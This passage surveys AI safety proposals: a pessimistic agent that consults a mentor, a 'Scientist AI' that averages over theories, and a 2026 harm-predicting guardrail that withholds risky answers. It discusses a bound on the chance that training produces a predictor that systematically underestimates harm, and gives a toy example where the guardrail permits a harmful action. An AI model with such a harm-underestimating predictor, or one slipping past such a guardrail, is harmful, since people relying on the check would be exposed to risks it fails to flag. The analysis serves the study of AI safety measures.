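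Adding a mentor is one way to limit the downsides of caution, as in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Its agent keeps the most probable models of the world, enough that their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and plans for the worst case among them. It sometimes asks the mentor what to do.

More recent proposals return to averaging over theories instead of committing to one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would weigh competing explanations by their fit and simplicity. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this into a system that approximates the Bayesian posterior and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

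Training might still return a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, so they bound the probability of this by

$$C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random predictors with similar loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most a thousand times as common, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They do not measure either factor in a trained network.

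Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether finite data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. In the quadratic example, suppose that $w_2$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal prior weight. The posterior probability of harm at $x=2$ is then one third, and repeating the measurements at 0 and 1 doesn't change it. A guardrail that permits any risk below 40% would allow the action even if the true value of $w_2$ were 1.
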